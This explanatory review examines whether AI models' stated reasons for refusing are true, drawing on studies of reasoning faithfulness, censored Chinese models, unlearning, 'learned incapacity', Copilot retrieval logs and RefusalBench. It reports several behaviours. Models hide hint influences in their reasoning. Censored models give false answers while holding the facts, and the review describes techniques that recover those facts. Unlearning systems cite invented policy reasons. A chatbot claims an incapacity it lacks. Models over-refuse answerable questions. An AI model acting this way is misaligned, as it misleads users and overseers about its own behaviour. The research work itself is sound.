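A more serious problem is that Mittal ran all the models on Microsoft's Azure service and counted blocks by Azure's filter as the models' refusals. The filter blocked the question "How do I hunt down a human?" before it reached o4-mini, so the block is not evidence that o4-mini follows its own rules.

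The filter may also partly explain a discrepancy in GPT-4.1's results. There were 20 rewritten prompts for every original, so its refusal rates imply a consistency score of about 0.25, but the reported score is 0.545. If the refusal rates exclude filter blocks and the score includes them, Azure's filter accounts for some of the difference.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning might seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, because there is not yet an answer to justify.

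Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning is complete by adding a hint, such as "Hint: A", to a multiple-choice question. If the model answers B without the hint and A with it, the hint changed the answer, and complete reasoning would mention it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) used this test and reported that models could follow a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

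A model's reasoning could omit an operator's instruction in the same way. Suppose the pharmacy's system prompt forbids answers about dosage limits, and the model's reasoning covers only the danger of an overdose before it refuses. That omission would be weak evidence that the instruction played no part. To test whether it did, the pharmacy would still have to remove the instruction and ask the same question again.

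In an earlier test, Lanham and colleagues (2023) corrupted the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. This can show whether a model relies on that reasoning, but not whether the reasoning leaves something out.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) objects that existing tests mostly depend on models falling for a trick or making reasoning errors. Better models do this less often, so the tests have less to measure. A model that ignores every planted hint has no hint to disclose as an influence, but it might still fail to mention something else that affected its answer.

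Mayne and colleagues devised a different test and got more encouraging results for written reasoning and for the explanations that users see. These results don't contradict the hint experiments, because a model's reasoning can help someone predict most of its answers and still omit the hint that changed one of them.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The new test starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model might read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient has heart disease and explain its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two details. The predictor makes one guess without the explanation and another with it. The score is:

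gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation removes 5 of the 25 percentage points of error, a gain of 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37%. The predictors' accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

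A model's own explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. If the predictors had benefited only from a sensible account of heart disease, the stronger model's explanation should have been at least as useful. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. This is a good reason to ask a model why it refused, though the answer needs checking.

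But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Someone who had read only the first explanation could not have known that the principle did not decide the case.

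Most of these tasks were yes-or-no predictions about subjects such as illness, income and whether an employee would leave, and none involved refusals. Explanations of refusals may be less informative, because training teaches models stock phrases for them, as with the model that warned of the dangers of blowing up a balloon.

### Training models to explain their refusals

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried to train better explanations by teaching models to predict the results of counterfactual tests on themselves. In the refusal task, the system prompt gave the user a role, such as an assistant in a children's homework programme or a certified sex-education teacher, and the model had to predict how its response would change without that line. The researchers had run each request with and without the line, so they knew the correct answer.

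Without this training, the main model, Qwen3-8B, matched the correct answer only 14–18% of the time on each of three tasks, even with some examples in the prompt. Two of these tasks concerned the model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. On the one that used planted hints, the trained model reached 88%.

The training also slightly changed Qwen's behaviour, which made some of the explanations it had learned from out of date. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% and 82% of the time on the two agreeableness tasks, and 63% of the time on refusals. So Qwen had not just learned to repeat explanations of its earlier behaviour, and measurements of its internal activations on the hint task supported this. The effect appeared only when the training also discouraged large changes in behaviour.

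The refusal data had a serious weakness because the user's role seldom affected the decision. Safety training tends to make models refuse almost every adversarial request, whatever the user's role. Cases in which the role turned an answer into a refusal were extremely rare, and the trained model never learned to predict them.

A model can do well on such data without learning much about itself. Suppose the role changes the decision for only two requests in 100. A model that always predicts "my response would not change" is right 98% of the time, but wrong about both requests where the role mattered. If those two requests were refused, the users who made them would be the ones who most needed to know about the role.

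Researchers could collect more useful examples by looking for requests that a model refuses only some of the time, since a small change is more likely to affect those.

### Predicting refusals and explaining one of them

The tests by Mayne and Mittal measure how well explanations or rules fit a model's behaviour over many cases. But a user usually wants to know why the model refused one particular request, and a reason that predicts most refusals can be wrong for that one.

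Suppose the pharmacy's customer asks why the assistant didn't answer her question about the sleeping pill, and it says that it doesn't discuss doses. This explanation predicts its behaviour well, because in tests it refuses 90 of 100 questions about doses and answers everything else. An engineer then removes the dosage rule from the system prompt and sends the customer's question ten times, and the assistant refuses every time. When the engineer restores the rule and turns off the guardrail, the assistant answers every time. The guardrail therefore caused the refusal, and her question was one of the few about doses that the assistant would have answered with only the rule in place.

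A stated reason can also correctly explain one refusal without helping to predict the next. "The search failed" may be such a reason if the connection to the pharmacy's documents fails for only a few seconds.

Sometimes even a correct reason explains only why a refusal was likely. GPT-4.1 refused most requests to repeat the page "Anti-abortion movements" and no requests to repeat "Skilled worker". The pages' content presumably accounts for this difference, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 refused one request and accepted another with the same text. A user who got one of the refusals could reasonably conclude that the page's content was a cause, and might still have got the text by asking again.

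## Missing knowledge or withheld knowledge: censored Chinese models

Rastogi tested claims of missing information by supplying the information. Such claims can also be tested by trying to get the information out of the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) did this with five open-weight models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse or falsely answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected the traditions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, Qwen3-32B replied that the government had always protected those traditions. But the model occasionally answered questions about Uyghurs truthfully.

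The main experiments used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers ran both on their own hardware, so unlike in Potash's tests, no provider's filter could have intervened.

### Building the questions and the reference facts

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Tibet and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 then scored each answer for accuracy, with 0 for a false answer, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct one. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting how many came from each subject. They used 10 to tune their techniques and the other 90 for the test.

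This selection favours false answers over refusals, because a question that Qwen always refused would average 50. The researchers deliberately selected questions this way because they expected a known technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse to succeed easily on questions that always led to refusals. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often these models refuse political questions in general.

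To get the reference facts, GPT-4.1-mini answered each question 20 times, and GPT-5.2 split the answers into individual claims. The researchers merged near-duplicates and kept claims that appeared at least three times and that a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged correct. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. One question was what led to the detention of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in late 2008. Two of its reference facts are that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy, and that Charter 08 was inspired by the Czechoslovak manifesto Charter 77.

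Language models wrote and checked the facts, so an error they share would count as true. This probably matters more when judging whether a single answer is false than for the overall results.

Each model answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash first classified answers as refusals if they contained no information about the subject. It gave the other answers an honesty score out of 100 for accuracy and completeness. It also marked each reference fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted, so leaving out a fact did not count as a falsehood.

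### What the models knew

The most reliable techniques worked without telling the model any of the facts. One filled the prompt with the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions. Another had the model continue plain text instead of replying as a chat assistant. A third trained it further on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects.

The table compares ordinary answers with answers under one of the better techniques for each model. A fact counts as recovered if the ten answers mentioned it correctly more often than they contradicted it. All figures except the honesty score are percentages.

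| Model | Technique | Honesty score | Facts recovered | Answers with a false statement | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Examples | 43 → 66 | 69 → 86 | 37 → 21 | 6 → 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Honesty training | 17 → 40 | 27 → 73 | 45 → 37 | 18 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Examples | 15 → 77 | 26 → 92 | 38 → 13 | 16 → 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Examples | 27 → 75 | 41 → 87 | 44 → 18 | 20 → 10 |
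| Qwen3.5-397B | Plain text | 27 → 76 | 40 → 81 | 44 → 14 | 19 → 5 |

GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the facts, recovered 98% of them. DeepSeek recovered nearly as many, so it had evidently learned most of what it omitted or denied in ordinary use. No technique eliminated false answers, and asking for the truth could increase refusals. When the system prompt told Qwen3-VL-8B to act as a neutral encyclopedia, its refusal rate rose from 18% to 35%.

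The techniques could not have taught the models these facts, because neither the examples nor the training data covered the censored subjects. The censored models had also written much of this material themselves, so they weren't copying a Western model's knowledge.

The reason the models withheld the facts is less certain. A model might alternate between true and false answers because its training text contained both official and independent accounts, even if nobody had trained it to suppress anything. But Qwen3-32B also became more truthful after examples of random chat unrelated to honesty, and extra training on ordinary chat had a similar effect. Neither seems likely to change which account a model treats as true. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that such material may disrupt the censorship training, which seems the better explanation. Only the developers could confirm it from their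 training records.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise their own untruthful answers, using only answers that were clearly truthful or clearly untruthful. An evasive answer could count as untruthful even if it contradicted none of the facts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers that the model flags and the share of truthful answers that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%.

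| Who judged the answer, and how | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92% | 96% |
| The same model, as if another model had written it | 86% | 83% |
| The same model, in a follow-up question about its last reply | 75% | 34% |

Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than chance when asked whether it had just said anything inaccurate. It answered yes after 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones. When the researchers presented the same answers to it as another model's work, it flagged 96% of the untruthful ones, but also 29% of the truthful ones. The contrast between the two methods is large, even though the 52% figure has a standard error of about nine points.

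A user who doubts an answer might therefore do better to paste it into a new conversation and ask whether it is accurate than to ask "Was that true?" in the same conversation. Judging an answer to be false is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than giving a correct one, because a model might recognise the style of official statements without knowing the facts. A simple detector applied to the models' internal activity also beat chance, at 71% for the larger model and 83% for the smaller.

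### Why success proves more than failure

A model that reliably gives a correct answer must have the information, but a model that fails to answer may have it too. In ten ordinary answers per question, DeepSeek neither mentioned nor contradicted 49% of the reference facts, so a tester could easily have concluded that it had never learned them. With the examples in the prompt, the figure fell to 4%.

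Repeating a question helps only if the model sometimes answers it. Suppose a model reveals a fact in 5% of its answers. Ten answers will all omit the fact about 60% of the time, but a hundred will all omit it only about 0.6% of the time. If a particular wording always triggers suppression, a thousand attempts with that wording will fail too. Three hundred failures would suggest that the model reveals the fact less than about 1% of the time when asked that way, but other ways of asking might still work.

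A correct answer can also mislead, for example when it is a lucky guess. If the pharmacy asks a model which of two doses is the limit, a model that picks at random has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. It would have a 38% chance of passing even the censorship study's stricter rule, which requires more correct answers than wrong ones. An open question is much safer, because a model is unlikely to name Charter 77 as the inspiration for Charter 08 by chance, and a model guessing at names would contradict itself far more often than it was right.

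The prompt can also reveal the answer. If an engineer asks whether ten tablets of the sleeping pill would be dangerous, a "yes" may only be agreement with the suggestion. The censorship study has this problem to some extent. One question mentions an incident in the Hong Kong metro in August 2019, and one of its reference facts is that large protests were taking place in Hong Kong that year. A model could infer some of that from the question. The plain-text technique also included a hint that the usual answer was censored, which might tell a model in which direction to guess. Neither clue would supply a detail such as Charter 77. Putting the same questions to a model that had never seen the facts would show how many of the 1,500 it could guess.

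The test also has to use the same version of the model, with web search turned off. If the assistant answers from documents, testers have to check separately what its search returned.

A reliable correct answer rules out a gap in the training data, but it doesn't establish that a policy rule caused the refusal, because a model can also fail to recall a fact when a question is worded unusually. The case for suppression is good here because the failures concern politically sensitive subjects and generic changes to the prompt recover many facts at once. Recovering one fact about a sleeping pill would be much weaker evidence that someone had told the model to hide it.

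### Removing knowledge on purpose

Developers can also deliberately create a data gap through *unlearning*. Some methods change the model's weights to erase information, but the model may then produce gibberish or invent an answer. Others leave the information in place and train or instruct the model to refuse, so someone may still be able to extract it. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines erasure with refusal.

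Their method uses a quantity called *energy*. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every possible next word a score, *z*. The energy is:

E = −log Σ exp(z)

The sum covers all the possible words, so energy is low when at least one word has a high score and high when none does. The researchers treat high energy as a sign that the model has no answer ready. They first train the model to have high energy on the material it should forget and low energy on the material it should keep. When someone asks a question, the system drafts a reply and averages the five highest energies in it. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system replaces the draft with a refusal.

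The system picks the wording of each refusal at random from a fixed list written by GPT-5.2. Most entries cite copyright, privacy, law or policy. In one test, the researchers erased facts the models had learned about fictional authors. When asked afterwards about the professions of one author's parents, the system replied that the question would "violate established safeguards". It cited "usage restrictions" for a question about the language another author wrote in, and "copyright or privacy implications" for one about a third author's parents.

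These reasons have no connection to the individual questions. A fictional author has no privacy to protect, and another random draw would have given a different reason. GPT-4o judged the replies and still gave one of the models 9.2 out of 10 for avoiding made-up information. The researchers wanted fluent refusals that mentioned the question, and their scoring did not specifically check whether the stated reason was true.

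A rival method in the same experiment left the knowledge in the model, used a filter to detect questions about the forbidden authors, and replied with phrases such as "I don't know" from an older list. Its replies suggested that the knowledge was missing when it was still there, whereas replies from the system that had erased the information cited policy. A user who took the wording at face value would have misidentified the cause in both cases.

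The accurate explanation would be "we removed it", which describes both a data gap and a policy, as with the leaflet the pharmacy manager removed. "I don't have that information" would be true but incomplete. Another phrase on the older list, "That hasn't been included in my training data", would be false, because the model had learned the facts before the developer erased them.

A developer could store the reason for each deletion and have the system return it. But the energy threshold alone may not identify a deleted subject, because it detects the lack of a confident answer. A question about something the model never learned might also trigger it, and the user would then get a policy reason even though nothing had been deleted. The developer could check by comparing the question with its list of deleted material. A business customer or outside researcher would need that list, or the model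 from before the deletion, to check.

It is also hard to prove that a deletion worked, because the evidence consists mostly of wrong answers. On a test of hazardous biology knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 65% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model without the knowledge should score about that, but so could a model that had learned to withhold it.

The researchers tried a stronger test on a model that had learned text from the Harry Potter books. Erasure reduced its score for reproducing the text from about 100 to 0, and one more round of training on the erased text raised it to 13. With NPO, an older erasure method, the same training raised the score from 10 to 69. Some of the recovery in both cases is relearning, because the extra training supplied the text again, but the higher score with NPO might also mean that more of the text had survived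 in the model. In the censorship study, the training data was unrelated to the hidden facts, so the facts that came back must already have been in the model.

### The argument for "learned incapacity"

A model may also claim that it can't do a task it seems able to do. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes an unnamed commercial chatbot that readily analysed other companies. When Lee asked it to analyse its own provider in the same way, it said that the function was unavailable or that it would need internal documents.

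Lee calls this *learned incapacity*, by analogy with learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying to escape a bad situation after repeated experiences they could not control. The proposed cause is RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which developers reward a model for responses that people prefer. If answers about certain subjects repeatedly earn low rewards, the model may learn to say "I can't" when asked about them, even though it can still answer.

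The inconsistency is the strongest part of the argument, because if public information is enough to analyse one company, a demand for internal documents about another looks like an excuse. But a model that can analyse other companies may have had little training data on its provider's recent policies, in which case the stated reason could be partly true. A line in the system prompt might also forbid comment on the provider, in which case the refusal need not have been learned from rewards. Lee also allows that the pattern could come from safety considerations, concerns about legal liability or side effects of training.

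The evidence cannot separate these explanations. It comes from Lee's own conversations in Korean with one model in December 2025. The abstract describes a single 86-turn session, but the methods section refers to several. Lee chose sessions in which the chatbot refused to analyse its provider but analysed others, so we can't tell how often this pattern occurs. Lee also pressed the chatbot repeatedly about its contradictions, which may have affected later replies. The full transcripts are confidential, so other researchers can't check how Lee classified them.

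Lee's mathematical model does not help separate the causes either. It gives the tendency to refuse as σ(β(A − C)), where A is the pressure from rules and training, C is the chatbot's competence at the task, β sets how sharply the tendency responds to the difference between them, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Raising A by one unit has the same effect as lowering C by one unit, so a refusal could come from strong pressure on a capable chatbot or weak pressure on an incapable one. Lee presents the formula as a description of behaviour and does not claim that A and C correspond to anything measurable inside the chatbot.

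A fairer comparison would give the chatbot the same invented facts about two companies, one of them its provider, and ask for the same analysis of each in a new conversation. The tester would swap the names and repeat the test many times. If the chatbot refused only when the facts carried its provider's name, missing information would not explain the difference. A business customer could run the same test through the API, without the consumer app's system prompt. If the refusals continued, training would be a more likely cause, although a filter or an instruction added by the provider could still cause them.

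## Document assistants: nothing found, or not permitted to look

A workplace assistant answers mainly from the company's files, so its answers depend more on what a search returns than on what the model learned in training. When an employee asks a question, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software, searches the company's files and email, adds the relevant text to the question and sends both to a language model.

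The search uses an *index*, a catalogue of the files' contents that the software prepares in advance. According to Microsoft's guide to the index, one part matches words and the other represents each text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A search for a colleague's email praising a supplier can therefore find one that uses the word "amazed". *Permission filtering* limits the results to files the user is already allowed to open, and the model writes its answer from those results.

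### Four reasons for finding nothing

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant for the engineering salary bands (the lowest and highest pay for each grade). The assistant replies, "I couldn't find anything about salary bands."

The company may never have written any salary bands down. Or there may be a file called "Compensation grades 2026" that the search missed, or ranked too low to pass on to the model. The search may have found the file, but the permission filter removed it because she doesn't work in human resources. Or the model may have received the file along with a line in the system prompt telling it not to discuss pay. She should rephrase her question if the search failed to pass on the file, and ask for access if the filter removed it, but rephrasing won't help if there is no file.

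The company's IT department could distinguish the four causes with the records in this table.

| Record | What it shows | Causes that look the same without it |
|---|---|---|
| Index contents | Whether the file was there to find | No such document; search missed it |
| Candidates before filtering | Whether the search found the file | Search missed it; permission filter removed it |
| Permission verdict for each candidate | Whether she could open the file | Permission filter removed it; search ranked it too low |
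| Candidates after filtering and ranking | Whether the model received the file | Search ranked it too low; instruction not to discuss pay |
| System prompt version | Whether the instruction applied | Instruction not to discuss pay; search missed it |

In some assistants the model decides whether to search, and a model told not to discuss pay may never search at all. The list of candidates is then empty, just as it would be after a search that missed the file.

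The second record matters most for permissions. The system would store each verdict beside a candidate, so a company that discards the first list loses the verdicts too. It then can't tell from the final list whether the search missed the salary file or the filter removed it.

The IT department could also run a counterfactual test by asking the same question from an HR manager's account. But Copilot ranks results partly by a person's connections and activity, so the file might rank higher for the manager for reasons unrelated to permission. A better test would be to give the employee's own account access to a dummy salary file, ask the question several times, then remove the access and ask again.

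### What Microsoft 365 Copilot records

Copilot's documentation describes several ways a salary file could be missing from the results. For example, administrators can exclude a whole site on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, from search, and Microsoft lists payroll and HR data among the things a company might exclude. An IT department that checked only the index would conclude that no salary file existed. The file would be missing because of a rule, like the leaflet that the pharmacy manager removed.

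An employee may also have permission to open a file that her search can't find. If HR shares the salary bands through a company-wide link, the file enters her part of the index only after she clicks the link. New files on shared sites enter the index once a day, so a file from this morning may not appear until tomorrow. Microsoft's list of file types for search by meaning doesn't include Excel spreadsheets, although the company says it will add more types. A question about "salary bands" could easily miss "Compensation grades 2026" if only the word search covered that file.

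Copilot's audit log records who asked, when, in which application and with which model. Its `AccessedResources` field lists the files that Copilot used. Microsoft's guide to the log describes two fields for each file. `Status` shows whether the access succeeded, and `PolicyDetails` can name a policy that blocked it. If such a policy stopped Copilot from reading the salary file, the employer could probably identify the file and the policy.

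An ordinary permission filter is harder to detect. The guide's table of common fields has no field for files that the search found but the filter removed. A missing document, a failed search and a permission filter could therefore all produce a record that doesn't mention the salary file. The table has no field for the system prompt either, but it includes the version of any custom agent involved. An employer that kept the instructions for each version could check whether the ban on discussing pay applied.

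Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* contains a sample record, from December 2023, of someone using Copilot in a Word document called "AboutElephants". The record's list of accessed files is empty, and nothing else in the record shows whether Copilot searched and found nothing or never searched. The page's field definitions also omit `PolicyDetails` and `Status`, so an employer should check that its own records contain these fields before relying on them.

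The audit log identifies each message by a number and leaves out the text, so a reader can't tell from the log alone that the reply was a refusal. For agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft offers a separate tool that "attempts to retrieve" the conversation. Microsoft keeps the audit records for 180 days by default, but the period depends on the customer's licence and settings.

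Some of the missing information is available elsewhere. For data that a company imports from other software, Microsoft lets administrators look up an item in the index, see who may view it and check a particular employee's access. An administrator can then tell whether a file is missing from the index or the employee isn't allowed to see it. But the administrator needs to know which file to look up, and the permissions may have changed since the employee asked.

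The employee sees only the reply. An outside researcher usually can't use a company's private assistant, and could at best build a similar one with invented files. Microsoft may keep more detailed search records than it gives its customers, and if so, it could identify a cause that the employer cannot.

### Why a company might hide the difference

The same ambiguity exists on the web, where it is sometimes deliberate. A web server normally returns the code 403 ("forbidden") for a page that the visitor isn't allowed to see and 404 ("not found") for a page that doesn't exist. But RFC 9110, the 2022 standard that defines these codes, lets a server return 404 for a forbidden page to hide that the page exists.

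A workplace assistant can have good reason to do the same. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that her company has a plan to close its Leeds factory, and asks the assistant about it. If it replies "You don't have permission to see that document", she learns that the document exists. If it says "nothing found" both for forbidden plans and for plans that don't exist, her estimate should stay at 10%. If the replies distinguished the two cases, she could ask about each factory in turn and find out which ones had closure plans without opening a file.

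Secrecy is harder to justify for the salary bands. Most employees would expect a large company to have them, so confirming that the file exists reveals little. Hiding it could lead the employee to think the company has no pay structure, or stop her from requesting access that HR would have granted.

No wording fully resolves this conflict. If the assistant gives a reply only when a forbidden document exists, the reply reveals that the document exists, but if it gives the same reply when there is no document, the employee can't tell which case she is in. The assistant could avoid misleading her by saying, "I found nothing in the documents you can open. There may be others that you can't." This is accurate whether the document doesn't exist, the search missed it or a permission filter hid it, and it gives her a reason to ask HR. It would be misleading if the model had been given the salary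 file and told not to discuss it.

The company could also attach a reference number to the reply, so that HR could look up the cause and decide what to tell her. Every "nothing found" reply would need a number, because if only permission refusals had one, it would again reveal that forbidden files exist. Alternatively, the company could set the level of secrecy for each file, so that the assistant confirms that the salary bands exist but not that the factory plan does.

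Copilot already explains one kind of block to people who have permission to open the file. A company can label files "Highly Confidential", for example, and forbid Copilot to use their contents, but Microsoft says such a file can still appear among the sources cited in the reply. An HR manager would see the salary file cited and could open it herself, while the engineer who lacked permission would see no sign of it.

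Another Copilot policy blocks questions that contain sensitive data, such as card numbers. Microsoft warns that while this feature is in preview, the message in Word, Excel and PowerPoint may not make clear that a company policy blocked the request. There is less reason for secrecy here because the employee typed the data herself. With a clearer message, she would know what to remove from her question without learning whether any document exists.

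### How well models identify the problem with a document

Even when the model receives every relevant document, it may misidentify why it can't answer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RefusalBench* by altering questions and documents so that each refusal had a known correct reason.

They started with 100 questions that all the leading models in the study could answer from a Wikipedia passage. Language models then rewrote the question or the passage to introduce one of six defects:

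- A necessary fact is missing.
- Two facts contradict each other.
- The wording has several plausible meanings.
- The question assumes something that the passage contradicts.
- The passage has the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question asks for a city's average income.
- The question asks for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't settle.

Each defect came in three strengths. At the lowest, a careful reader could work around the problem, so the model should still answer. At the other two, it should refuse. Four models wrote the altered versions, and the researchers kept a version only if all four approved it. The finished test had 1,600 cases. An expert checked 180 of them and judged 93% valid.

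The models had to answer or return a code for the defect. Muhamed and colleagues counted a refusal as accurate only if the code was also correct. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, refusing accurately in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. On a harder test with ten passages per question, it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Claude Sonnet 4 had also helped to write the cases, approve them and judge the answers, which could have favoured it, although a judge has little discretion when checking whether two codes match.

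Deciding when to refuse and identifying the reason proved to be separate skills. When GPT-4o was right to refuse, it named the correct defect only 54.1% of the time. It refused most of the unanswerable questions, but also 62.8% of the questions it should have answered. The paper puts GPT-4o's missed refusals at 4.3% in one place, but a figure elsewhere in the paper implies 11.6%.

GPT-4o identified the defect in 98.2% of the cases where a fact was missing, but in fewer than 52% of the cases for each of the other five defects. Other models also used "missing information" as a catch-all, and it made up 25% of all predictions. The six defects were about equally common in the test, so "missing information" was the correct code for about 17% of the cases that called for a refusal. If the 25% refers to those cases, at least a third of the "missing information" codes were wrong.

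The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. In a version of the test that asked for it, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 68.5% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 90%. Letting it reason longer before answering raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

An assistant that reports no information on salary bands could therefore have a file with two conflicting sets of figures, or a file that gives the bands for the whole company but not for engineers. The employee might get a better answer by asking what the assistant did find.

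None of RefusalBench's codes covers the permission problem, so even a perfect score would not solve it. If the filter has removed the salary file, the remaining documents do lack the salary bands, so "missing information" is the best answer the model can give. Only the search software can record that the file was removed.

### Missing evidence or an instruction to refuse

An instruction can also make a model more likely to report that evidence is missing. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 900 questions about 176 images. None of the images contained enough evidence to answer the questions asked about them. Some questions relied on outside context, for example, and others assumed something false.

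Three open models received each question under seven conditions. One condition included only the image and the question. In the others, the researchers added one of three instructions before or after the question. The first told the model to refuse if the image lacked evidence. The second told it to refuse unsafe requests and answer the rest normally, though none of the questions were unsafe. The third told it to refuse anything that "should not be answered", without specifying what that meant. All three instructions asked for an explanation.

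Another language model, Qwen3.5, classified each response as an answer, a refusal for lack of evidence, a refusal for safety reasons, or a refusal with no clear reason. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused, with the percentage refused for lack of evidence in brackets.

| Instruction | Position | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14 (9) | 27 (19) | 35 (24) |
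| Lack of evidence | Before | 41 (32) | 65 (55) | 65 (56) |
| Lack of evidence | After | 33 (26) | 57 (49) | 80 (71) |
| Safety | Before | 27 (16) | 33 (19) | 33 (23) |
| Safety | After | 24 (15) | 27 (16) | 32 (19) |
| General | Before | 55 (37) | 57 (41) | 56 (44) |
| General | After | 47 (33) | 45 (34) | 62 (48) |

The images were equally uninformative in all seven conditions, so the missing evidence can't explain the differences between rows. For about 39% of the questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered without an instruction but refused for lack of evidence when the first instruction was placed after the question. The instruction was therefore a cause of those refusals, even though the stated reason was about the image.

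The stated reason could still be true. The model may have noticed the lack of evidence in both conditions and needed the instruction before it would refuse. The results for the general instruction give this some support, because most of the refusals cited missing evidence even though the instruction didn't mention it. But that instruction also asked the model to explain why it refused, and missing evidence is the obvious reason to give for refusing a harmless question that has no answer.

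When the safety instruction came before the question, InternVL3-2B's refusals rose from 125 to 244, but only 12 of the 244 cited safety, while 144 cited missing evidence. The effect was much smaller for InternVL3-8B, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused slightly less often with the instruction than without it. So in at least some models, a rule about one subject can produce refusals that give an unrelated reason. For example, a workplace assistant with a rule about pay might say "I couldn't find that" more often, and the wording would not reveal the rule.

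Totals can also hide changes in individual answers. With the safety instruction before the question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but the model began refusing 6.3% of the questions and answering another 7.9% that it had previously refused. A company that compared only the totals before and after changing its system prompt would miss most of these changes.

A tester also needs similar questions that do have answers, to tell whether a model refuses because it recognises that evidence is missing or because it was instructed to refuse. Suresh and colleagues tried requests such as "Explain what is in the image", which the models never refused, but these are much easier than the main questions. A company could test its own assistant with more closely matched questions by giving it a file with salary bands for technicians but not for engineers, and asking about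 both under the same system prompt. If the search returns the file each time and the assistant still claims to have found nothing for technicians, missing information can't be the reason.

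## Signals of the cause inside the model

Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can examine its calculations as well as its replies. Usually only the developer has the weights of a closed model such as Claude. Anyone with suitable hardware can examine the calculations of open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama, so the pharmacy could do this with its assistant only if it ran an open-weight model itself.

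### Activations, features and probes

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called *activations*. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and computes 2,048 activations per token in each.

A single activation rarely means much because models use each one for many purposes, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. A *feature* is a pattern that tends to appear with a recognisable subject or situation, such as basketball or a dangerous request. Researchers read texts in which a feature is strongly active and then name it, so the name is their interpretation.

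A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads activations. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The *h* values are the activations, the *w* values are the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. To build a probe for refusals, a researcher might take 500 prompts that the model refused and 500 that it answered, and adjust the weights until refusals score above zero and answers score below zero. The researcher then tests the probe on new prompts.

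A probe can predict refusals accurately without detecting their cause. If all the refused prompts mention the year 2026, the probe may have learned to detect the year, and a program that reads only the prompt could predict the refusals just as well. Researchers can check whether the model uses a signal with a counterfactual test inside the model, in which they strengthen or weaken the signal and see whether the reply changes.

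### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku says it can't answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features led to refusals in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute model that imitates Haiku using 30 million features, and graphed how those features influenced one another and the next word. Because the graphs describe the substitute, the researchers checked the main steps by changing features in Haiku itself.

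When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The graph traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated a "known answer" group, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

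On this account, Haiku declines unless it recognises the subject, and the interventions mostly supported this. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the probability that the reply opened with a refusal fell from 99.7% to 9%, and chess became the most likely answer. Weakening the same features in the Jordan question produced words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question. Many of the changes also had to be far larger than the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

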